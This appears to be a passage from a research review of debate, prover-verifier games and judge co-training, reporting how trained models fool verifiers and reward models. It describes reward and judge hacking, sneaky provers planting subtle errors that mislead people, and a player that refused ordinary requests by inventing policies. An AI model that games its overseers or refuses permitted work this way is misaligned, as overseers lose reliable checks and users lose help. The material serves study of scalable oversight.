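| Untrained critic | A separate frozen model | The same model as the proposer, told never to concede |
| Judge | Reasons, then votes eight times | Gives the probability of a one-word verdict |
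| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs |
| Evidence on critic training | Preliminary runs, reported in a sentence | No detectable effect, with wide margins of error |

Reinforcement learning lets a proposer discover a trick on one problem and reuse it on all the others, as Alice did when she impersonated the judge. A fixed critic that handles ordinary mistakes may fail against a tactic that emerges later in training. Selection can only pick from what the untrained model already writes, so the critic faces fewer new tactics. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge this limit and think critic training might start to help once the proposer has learned to beat the fixed critic.

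DeepMind's evidence is also weaker than the word "essential" suggests. Its fixed critics were separate models, so the comparison changed both the model used as critic and its training. Perhaps those critics were no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, in which case Elasky and colleagues' findings suggest they would not help. In DeepMind's main runs, Alice and Bob also shared one set of weights, so practice at criticism may have improved the solutions directly.

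A fairer test would train one Alice against a frozen copy of the original Bob and another against a Bob that keeps learning, then compare the two Alices under the same judge and word limit. Until someone runs this test, the evidence for adding a competent critic is stronger than the evidence for training the critic.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In prover–estimator debate, the second player, Bob, has a less combative role because he only assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both roles on reading questions. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final sub-claims by majority vote over several checks.

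Bob trained after every round of debates. His penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability for a sub-claim and the sub-claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Alice trained every fifth round and earned rewards for exposing Bob's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and Alice's reward stayed mostly negative. Her outputs stayed close to the original model's, so she behaved much like an untrained player that sometimes won by chance. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob rated most of them near 0.5 although he could see the passage.

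Guan and Hou describe this as a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, and write in their abstract that players exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But the measurements mostly show that the players failed to learn anything, including how to exploit Bob. Small models that cannot split a claim sensibly or judge a passage would produce the same results even if the incentives were sound. Guan and Hou list model size among the study's limitations, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds.

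Guan and Hou's experiment shows that an honest equilibrium is of little use if the players get no usable signal during training. Incoherent sub-claims made the final judgments noisy, which made Bob's probabilities harder to improve and Alice's rewards less informative. To break this cycle, they propose first training Bob alone on sub-claims with reliable answers, and starting to train Alice only once his probabilities are accurate.

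## Sneaky provers and legibility training

The players in Guan and Hou's experiment learned little because their training signal was too noisy. Prover–verifier games can give a clearer signal because developers use problems with known answers. As the verifier learns to reject the sneaky prover's false solutions, the helpful prover should learn to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues call such solutions *legible*, meaning a reader can follow them well enough to spot any error.

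### Who commits first

Prover–verifier games can differ in when the prover chooses a strategy, when the verifier chooses one, and when the problem appears. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders, including those in which the players choose at the same time.

| Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses first; the prover and the problem follow in either order (2 orders) | All are complete and sound |
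| Both players choose at once, then the problem appears (1 order) | Some are complete and sound; in others the verifier ignores the prover |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then the problem appears (1 order) | The prover's messages carry no information |
| The problem appears before the verifier chooses (4 orders) | The verifier needs no proof |

In the last four orders, the verifier can adopt the rule "always answer yes" if yes is correct, and "always answer no" otherwise. Either rule gives the right answer to that problem but doesn't help the verifier judge the next one.

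Committing first works because the verifier can foresee the prover's response. If a false proof could pass its rule, the verifier would do better to switch to a rule that is complete and sound.

Finding the best rule for the verifier to commit to takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues alternated between updating the prover and the verifier. They then tested the resulting verifier by freezing it and either training the prover further against it or adjusting the prover's messages directly to win acceptance. In one task, each image contained a small red or blue plus sign, and the verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover told the verifier where to look and always wanted it to report a blue plus. The trained verifier recognised every blue plus and almost never accepted a false claim, even under these attacks. A second verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover,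 accepted every false claim, presumably because it had never needed to check a claim.

### A theorem and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues extended the theory to problems where the prover also chooses the answer. The verifier first commits to a rule that scores each solution from 0 to 1. They proved that the strategies form a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the game is complete and sound. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem and gets the full score, and soundness means every wrong solution scores 0. If some wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would submit it, and the verifier would do better to commit to a different rule.

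The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- Some available verifier can score every solution correctly.
- The provers can produce any solution to any problem.
- The provers always find their best response to the verifier.

Real models do not meet these conditions. A language model can write only some of the possible solutions and picks among them partly at random, and training finds at best an approximate equilibrium. The first assumption matters most for a judge with systematic errors. It fails, for example, if a small model cannot learn to notice that Alice's answer of 300 comes from subtracting the multiples of 10 twice.

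Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, identified another weakness. The result by Anil and colleagues restricts the players' strategies, for example by requiring the prover to send the same message each time it sees the same problem. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. Hammond and Adam-Day made the two correspond again by letting the verifier question the prover over several turns and by basing the players' payoffs on the worst case instead of the average. If a verifier is always fooled by one problem in 1,000 and never by the others, its average error is 0.1 per cent but its worst-case error is 100 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues, like most developers, trained their verifier on average error.

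### One round of training

The 2024 experiment used school mathematics problems, including about 100,000 synthetic ones, and models from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, pretraining the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computation as pretraining the prover. Kirchner and colleagues set aside half of the problems for each player. A round had five steps:

1. Provers write solutions to the verifier's problems. In round 0, the starting prover writes them all. Later, provers from earlier rounds also contribute, with an equal share for each round. Half of each prover's solutions are correct.
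2. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. A fresh copy of the prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Its instructions assign it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. The round stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Some runs instead lasted a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 training steps.
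5. The new prover's solutions join the mixture for the next verifier, and both models return to their starting weights.

Only the mixture of solutions changes from one round to the next, not the number per problem, so later verifiers train on more varied mistakes but not on more examples.

### What each role earns

To calculate the reward in step 3, the researchers take each solution's score and subtract the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. If the difference is zero or negative, the reward is −1, whether or not the answer is right. If it is positive, the prover earns that amount when the answer fits its role and loses it otherwise.

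Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the counting problem, where the correct answer is 400, and their average score is 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Helpful role earns | Sneaky role earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, convincing | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 300, convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 400, unconvincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 300, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

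The helpful prover loses less by giving a convincing wrong answer (300) than an unconvincing correct one (400). This breaks a condition of the theorem, which requires any answer that fits the prover's role to receive more reward than any answer that does not. Kirchner and colleagues broke the condition deliberately, so that the provers would learn to be convincing first.

They also tried a reward that meets the condition. A prover receives the verifier's score for an answer that fits its role and −2 for any other, so the helpful prover receives 0.5 for an unconvincing 400 and −2 for a convincing 300. But the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles too early, so the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky style instead of checking the mathematics.

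To examine this, they trained a very small model to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a solution. Under the main reward, the model could tell the two apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance throughout the last round. Under the alternative reward, they stayed easy to tell apart. A verifier that relies on style can look accurate in training and still accept an incorrect solution written in the helpful prover's style.

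### How the false solutions changed

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), explains that each trick stopped working in the next round because the verifier had by then trained on examples of it. The sneaky prover had to find a new trick each time, and training ended once it could no longer convince the verifier.

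The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions became fewer and harder to see as training went on. In a problem from round 0, three exams take three hours in total. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long. The sneaky prover made three errors, calculating that 45 + 90 = 110, that three hours are 150 minutes, and that 150 − 110 = 33. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky prover made one error, dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then correctly rounded its result up to 4 gallons and split the cost, so each flatmate paid $100 instead of $75.

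Some flaws involved misreading the problem instead of miscalculating. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. But progress was uneven. In another convincing solution from round 3, the prover treated November as having 11 days.

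The researchers also had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. In later rounds, the worst portion of each solution still got a very low rating, but the average rating rose. This is consistent with each solution having a single flaw in otherwise sound reasoning.

### How hard the verifier was to fool

The sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool the verifier in each successive round. This could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with no helpful role. They trained these attackers on three rewards: the main one, the alternative one, and the verifier's score alone. The results depended on how much computation went into pretraining the verifier relative to the prover.

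| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Equal | The verifier did not become harder to fool; the prover was accurate but hard to follow |

With the smallest verifier, the prover answered the question about Shawna's father with "385 dollars", after a long passage about how it would define some useful concepts. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this small may be unable to check solutions at all. A verifier the same size as the prover may fail because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed either case.

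The attacks also cannot establish soundness. Fooling the verifier took more training than before, but a different attack might still have done it quickly.

In a separate series of runs, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, as when a player trains on a judge's verdicts. Each round continued until fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's answers were right. The next verifier then trained on right and wrong solutions from the whole round. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and larger verifiers let the prover reach a higher accuracy first. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most. However, these verifiers did not consistently become better at resisting a prover trained to be sneaky.

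### Tests with people

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments of whether a solution was correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting prover, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a prover trained only to get correct answers.

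The prover trained only for correct answers wrote increasingly long solutions that solved each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

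These results cover unintended mistakes, because the helpful prover was trained to produce correct solutions. An earlier pilot tested whether people could resist deliberate deception by having 10 contractors judge sneaky solutions with a one-minute limit. Their accuracy was fairly high at first but fell in later rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot was flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgments, and fatigue alone could have produced the decline. The study's abstract reports the decline as a finding without this warning. If the decline is real, legibility training produced a sneaky prover that was better at fooling people even as the small verifier became harder to fool. The same pilot also produced the finding that people did not get better at judging the convincingness-only solutions from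 round to round.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a gap researchers call the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved about half as much as the other. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other.

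The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. It also had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could work out the answer in any way and another could rewrite the working as a clear proof.

Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026 with a *decoupled* game. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's working as a proof of the same answer, a sneaky translator writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and the verifier scores both. They also proved a version of the earlier theorem for this game. At equilibrium, the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts its proofs of correct answers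 and rejects all proofs of wrong ones.

The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was an even smaller Qwen model. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax nearly disappears in this experiment, but the design almost guarantees that result because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer. The translator only has to copy the answer, and it did so 99.8 per cent of the time. The comparison with the ordinary game also exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee's version of that game lost 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 in the 2024 study, and they suggest that their prover may have done badly partly because it could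 not reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translated proofs easier to check, but they published sample outputs. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator listed 42 and 126 and then gave the answer, 168. The sneaky translator listed the same two numbers and answered 126. Kim and Lee present the faithful proof as an improvement because it is short, but it leaves out the addition, which is the step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

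The faithful translator also has to argue for the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43 per cent of the test problems. In Kim and Lee's theorem, the translator gets more reward when it makes wrong answers convincing. The reward they used in training partly corrects this by penalising convincing proofs of wrong answers.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less helpful to a much weaker model, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions, gave the first part of each to the weaker model, and measured how often it could finish the problem. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and DeepSeek-R1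 third, and both were among the four most accurate.

The test used only reasoning that had led to correct answers, so it did not directly measure whether a weak model could catch an error. Roytburg and colleagues found that helpfulness partly predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less informative for reasoning that depended on facts.

### Other prover–verifier training since 2024

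Several later projects use a deceptive player mainly to improve the checker. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a sneaky generator to alter one step of a correct solution and a critic to detect the change. Nobody had to label the altered steps, because another model tested them by trying to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers counted the altered step as wrong only if the model succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

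The critic's average score for telling right steps from wrong ones rose from 70.8 to 76.8 per cent after one round of this game, and to 77.7 per cent after two. But on a second test set, the critic flagged too many steps as wrong after the first round. It caught 86 per cent of wrong steps, up from 74, but accepted only 59 per cent of correct ones, down from 68. After the second round, it caught 77 per cent of wrong steps and accepted 75 per cent of correct ones.

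The generator and critic also had to be fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2 per cent of the time, and training on those contests lowered the critic's score from 76.8 to 72.0 per cent. The researchers avoided this decline by pairing the generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5 per cent of the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on programs that might contain a subtle bug. Every version of the game made the verifier more accurate than training it alone did. The gain was largest, at about 11 per cent, when the verifier could question one or two provers over several turns. Most versions also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, a rough measure of its blind spots. However, a change to the training method greatly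 improved the verifier trained alone, so some of the original advantage may not have come from the provers.

Other designs change who deceives whom. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), the prover attempts a mathematics problem, and a critic then points out the error if the solution is wrong or invents one if it is right. The prover must decide whether to change its answer without knowing which kind of critic it faces, so it cannot win by always trusting criticism or always ignoring it.

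*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a prover that trains against a learned verifier and also assesses its own proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, the prover tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier did not. The researchers then rewarded accurate self-assessment as well as good proofs.

Most of this work measures how often a verifier errs against the provers it has encountered. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes such average-case guarantees from guarantees that hold against every prover strategy. It cites work on "self-proving models", in which a prover learns to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that is sound against every prover. That approach only works for tasks where someone can write such a verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) instead studies how to learn a verifier that checks reasoning step by step, with guarantees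 that hold whether the reasoning comes from a fixed model, a model still in training, or an adversary.

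## Freezing the judge or training it with the players

In legibility training, the verifier learned from false solutions produced in earlier rounds, whereas the judge in most debate experiments stayed frozen. A frozen judge keeps the players' payoffs fixed, so they can search for its errors throughout training, and an error that works once keeps working. A judge trained alongside the players can change those payoffs by learning to reject errors they have found, but its training requires known answers or judgments more reliable than its own.

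Many co-trained judges, like the verifier in legibility training, are really a series of frozen judges. Each version lasts until the players find an exploit, a pattern that makes the judge accept false answers.

### One update cycle

Suppose Alice can solve 70 per cent of her problems, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions. On the problems she can't solve, she cites a theorem that does not exist, and the judge accepts this 60 per cent of the time. Retraining the judge lowers that to 10 per cent, and Alice then finds a second exploit.

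| Stage | Judge accepts her current exploit | Alice's average reward | Accepted answers that are wrong | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice finds exploit A | 60% | 0.81 | 22% | 0.30 |
| Judge learns to reject A | 10% | 0.66 | 5% | 0.80 |
| Alice finds exploit B | 50% | 0.78 | 19% | 0.40 |

Retraining the judge more than doubles what Alice gains from being right, but exploit B soon brings her reward almost back to its old level. A test on ordinary solutions might not reveal any of these changes.

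### Rarer exploits or merely different ones

Suppose the judge has 100 undiscovered exploits and Alice tries each one about once in 100,000 answers. She then finds one after 1,000 answers on average. If each retraining closes one exploit and opens another, every later search also takes 1,000 answers on average. If each retraining closes a fifth of the remaining exploits and opens none, about 11 are left after ten rounds, and a search takes about 9,300 answers. If each retraining closes a fifth but opens five new ones, the number of exploits settles at 25, and a search takes 4,000 answers.

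Retraining the judge makes exploits rarer only if the judge learns to reject exploits beyond its training examples, it continues to reject them later, and retraining introduces fewer weaknesses than it removes.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. Human raters judged that 79 to 100 per cent of the attacks on three leading reward models succeeded. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation.

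The researchers then retrained smaller reward models with about 1,000 attacks as examples of bad responses. After two rounds, the same attack method no longer worked. Players trained against the new judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps, though the whole process took three times as much computation. In a simulated version of the experiment, the players' best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying judge hacking.

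Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report a less hopeful result in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They tried to repair a reward model for counselling replies by adding about 15,000 pairs with known exploits to its original 30,000. A new player hacked the repaired model too, mostly with different exploits. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent.

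The two results are compatible, because Bukharin and colleagues repeated one method of attack, while the new player in the counselling study could exploit any weakness in the judge. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against others. For example, a model that resists word swaps may still mis-score a text with an inserted sentence. Combining several kinds of attack in training gave broader protection and reduced reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues also warn that a short search for exploits can make a model look much safer than it is.

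*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed the cycle for four rounds. A large reward model, standing in for human raters, labelled the latest player's outputs, and a much smaller reward model learned from these labels. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some exploitation remained. This resembles the case where the number of exploits settles above zero, although four rounds with small models cannot establish where it would settle.

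### Frozen and updated judges side by side

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early experiment in which Radhakrishnan trained the judge and the debaters at the same time. The debaters, based on Claude 2, learned by winning debates about reading questions, and the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 per cent to 74.7 after 25 training steps and 77.7 after 50. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67 per cent, so the judge trained with the debaters had become better at evaluating arguments. The update does not compare these results with those of debaters trained against a frozen judge.

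*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen judge with an updated one for a lone player solving mathematics problems. Both judges saw the correct answer and the player's solution. The updated judge trained alongside the player at each step on pairs of solutions. Each pair contained a solution by the player that a rule-based checker had accepted and a version of it that a helper model had rewritten to reach a wrong answer. The table shows the player's average accuracy on five sets of problems.

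| Player | Before training | Checker alone | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.9% | 57.5% | 38.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

With the frozen judge, the Qwen player's accuracy collapsed around step 120 as its reward approached the maximum of 1, whereas its reward stayed near 0.5 with the updated judge. The updated judge's accuracy on a separate test barely changed from 89.7 per cent, so updating protected the judge from exploitation by the player without making it noticeably more accurate in general.

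The experiment is strong evidence that updating the judge can prevent a collapse. It is weaker evidence that co-training can replace reliable labels, because 96 per cent of the solutions the checker accepted were correct, and using the checker as the only reward worked almost as well as using the updated judge.

Other comparisons favour judges trained along with the players. In *V1* (2026), a verifier trained on the generator's current solutions did better on every benchmark than one trained on solutions collected beforehand. *RL Tango* (2025) trained a generator and a verifier in alternation. The verifier learned only from whether final answers were right, yet it also became better at finding wrong steps. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used no answer key. Its frozen verifier became less accurate as the generator changed, while one that trained alongside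 the generator became more accurate.

### How co-training can fail

The judge may learn to recognise the dishonest player's style instead of the error, as probably happened under one of the rewards Kirchner and colleagues tried. Hong and colleagues' method carries a similar risk because the helper model writes every wrong example, though the helper started as a copy of the player. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting players worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. Developers could test whether the judge relies on style by rewriting correct solutions in the dishonest player's style and checking whether the judge still accepts them.

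A judge trained to reject new exploits can also forget how to reject old ones. If learning to reject exploit B raises its acceptance of exploit A back to 60 per cent, Alice can alternate between the two indefinitely. Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each new reward model on data from all rounds, although this takes more computation each round. Using only the latest data, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well.

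When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's player, it often could not unlearn habits it had picked up against the old judge. Restarting from the original model was more reliable, but it discarded any useful skills the player had gained.

Training the judge with the players also risks teaching them to agree whether or not the solutions are correct. *Sci-CoE* (2026) explains that a verifier rewarded only when solutions pass its checks can turn to trivial checks, such as whether the answer has the right format. Accepting everything is then an equilibrium that earns both players the maximum reward. The risk is greater when one model plays both roles. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model raises its reward by approving more answers instead of writing better ones. The judge's reward must therefore depend on something other than agreement.

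Finally, the judge learns any errors in its labels. If human raters accept exploit A 60 per cent of the time, a judge that imitates them will do the same, and retraining it on their labels will not lower the rate to 10 per cent. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the observed reward includes a bonus for hacking, so a reward model that kept learning from it would learn the bonus too. Li and colleagues reduce one kind of label error by penalising their verifier more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one.

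### Options without known answers

One substitute for an answer key is to have the model answer each question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoVerRL* of a "consensus trap", in which training on these votes makes the model's answers more uniform and reinforces its consistent mistakes. They also used the votes to train a verifier, which filtered out some of the wrong labels. The model's accuracy at checking its own answers rose from about 55 to over 85 per cent.

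Li and colleagues trust the vote more selectively. When a large majority agrees, its answer serves as the label for both the generator and the verifier. When agreement is low, the verifier examines the leading candidates, and training skips the question if none passes. The smaller of their two models averaged 42.5 per cent accuracy with this method, compared with 32.7 per cent with plain voting and 45.6 per cent with training on true answers. Most of the tests were in mathematics, where a large majority is usually right, but an error that nearly all the answers share would still become a label.

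Periodic human relabelling brings in judgments from outside the model. People can easily reject gibberish or a repeated prompt, but relabelling does not help with exploits that fool people too. Disagreement between reward models can help decide which responses people should check. Bukharin and colleagues found that this disagreement had almost no relation to quality for ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05) but a strong one for attacks (−0.70). A large disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask a person, but this method misses any exploit that both models accept.

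Developers could instead choose a stronger frozen judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, enlarging non-reasoning judges from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed judge hacking. A small judge that learned to copy the reasoning of a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, at first seemed to solve the problem, because a Llama player trained against it eventually scored very well when the stronger model judged it too.

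But the player fooled both judges by refusing the request, inventing a policy that forbade it, and adding a note praising the refusal. In one case it refused to write a short essay about good habits. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred this player to a baseline model in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, but it still worked. A stronger judge may therefore share the weaknesses of the one it replaces.

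Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose one judge accepts an exploit 60 per cent of the time and another accepts it 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and both must approve, the exploit succeeds 6 per cent of the time. But correct solutions, which each judge accepts 90 per cent of the time, then pass only 81 per cent of the time. If both judges accept an exploit on the same 60 per cent of answers, it still succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

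Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on the others in Bukharin and colleagues' tests, but this may partly reflect their method, which deliberately looked for responses that a second model would score low. The invented-policy trick shows that exploits can spread between model families. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models from successive rounds helped little when the models were very small, and more when they were larger.

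Baldo and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the reward model frozen and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a strong language model reads 32 responses with their scores and may write a penalty for a suspicious habit. Another model checks every new response for the listed habits. With the reward model alone, about 60 per cent of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every short story contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, final scores on separate benchmarks were higher for counselling (3.80 against 3.37) and creative writing (60.5 against 54.8). The method can catch only habits that have already appeared and that the language model recognises as bad.

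### The case for a frozen, trusted judge

Freezing is the better choice when developers trust the judge more than any labels they could collect during training. Tests of a frozen judge stay valid, so developers don't have to repeat them as they would after each update. Freezing also prevents players from influencing the judge through its training examples. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, a frozen reward model was sufficient in tasks where it already captured the true reward, but players exploited its errors in other tasks.

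A frozen judge may also be good enough for a short training run. Before the collapse in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen player reached about 58 per cent on one set of problems, the same as its final score with the updated judge. Developers could have seen the warning, a sudden rise in reward, without an answer key, although Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the turning point is not always so visible.

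Radhakrishnan suggested combining the two designs. Developers would first train the judge and debaters together on tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and train new debaters on a different task. This would keep unreliable labels out of the judge's training. However, the judge's skill would have to carry over to the new task, and the debaters could still search for its remaining errors.
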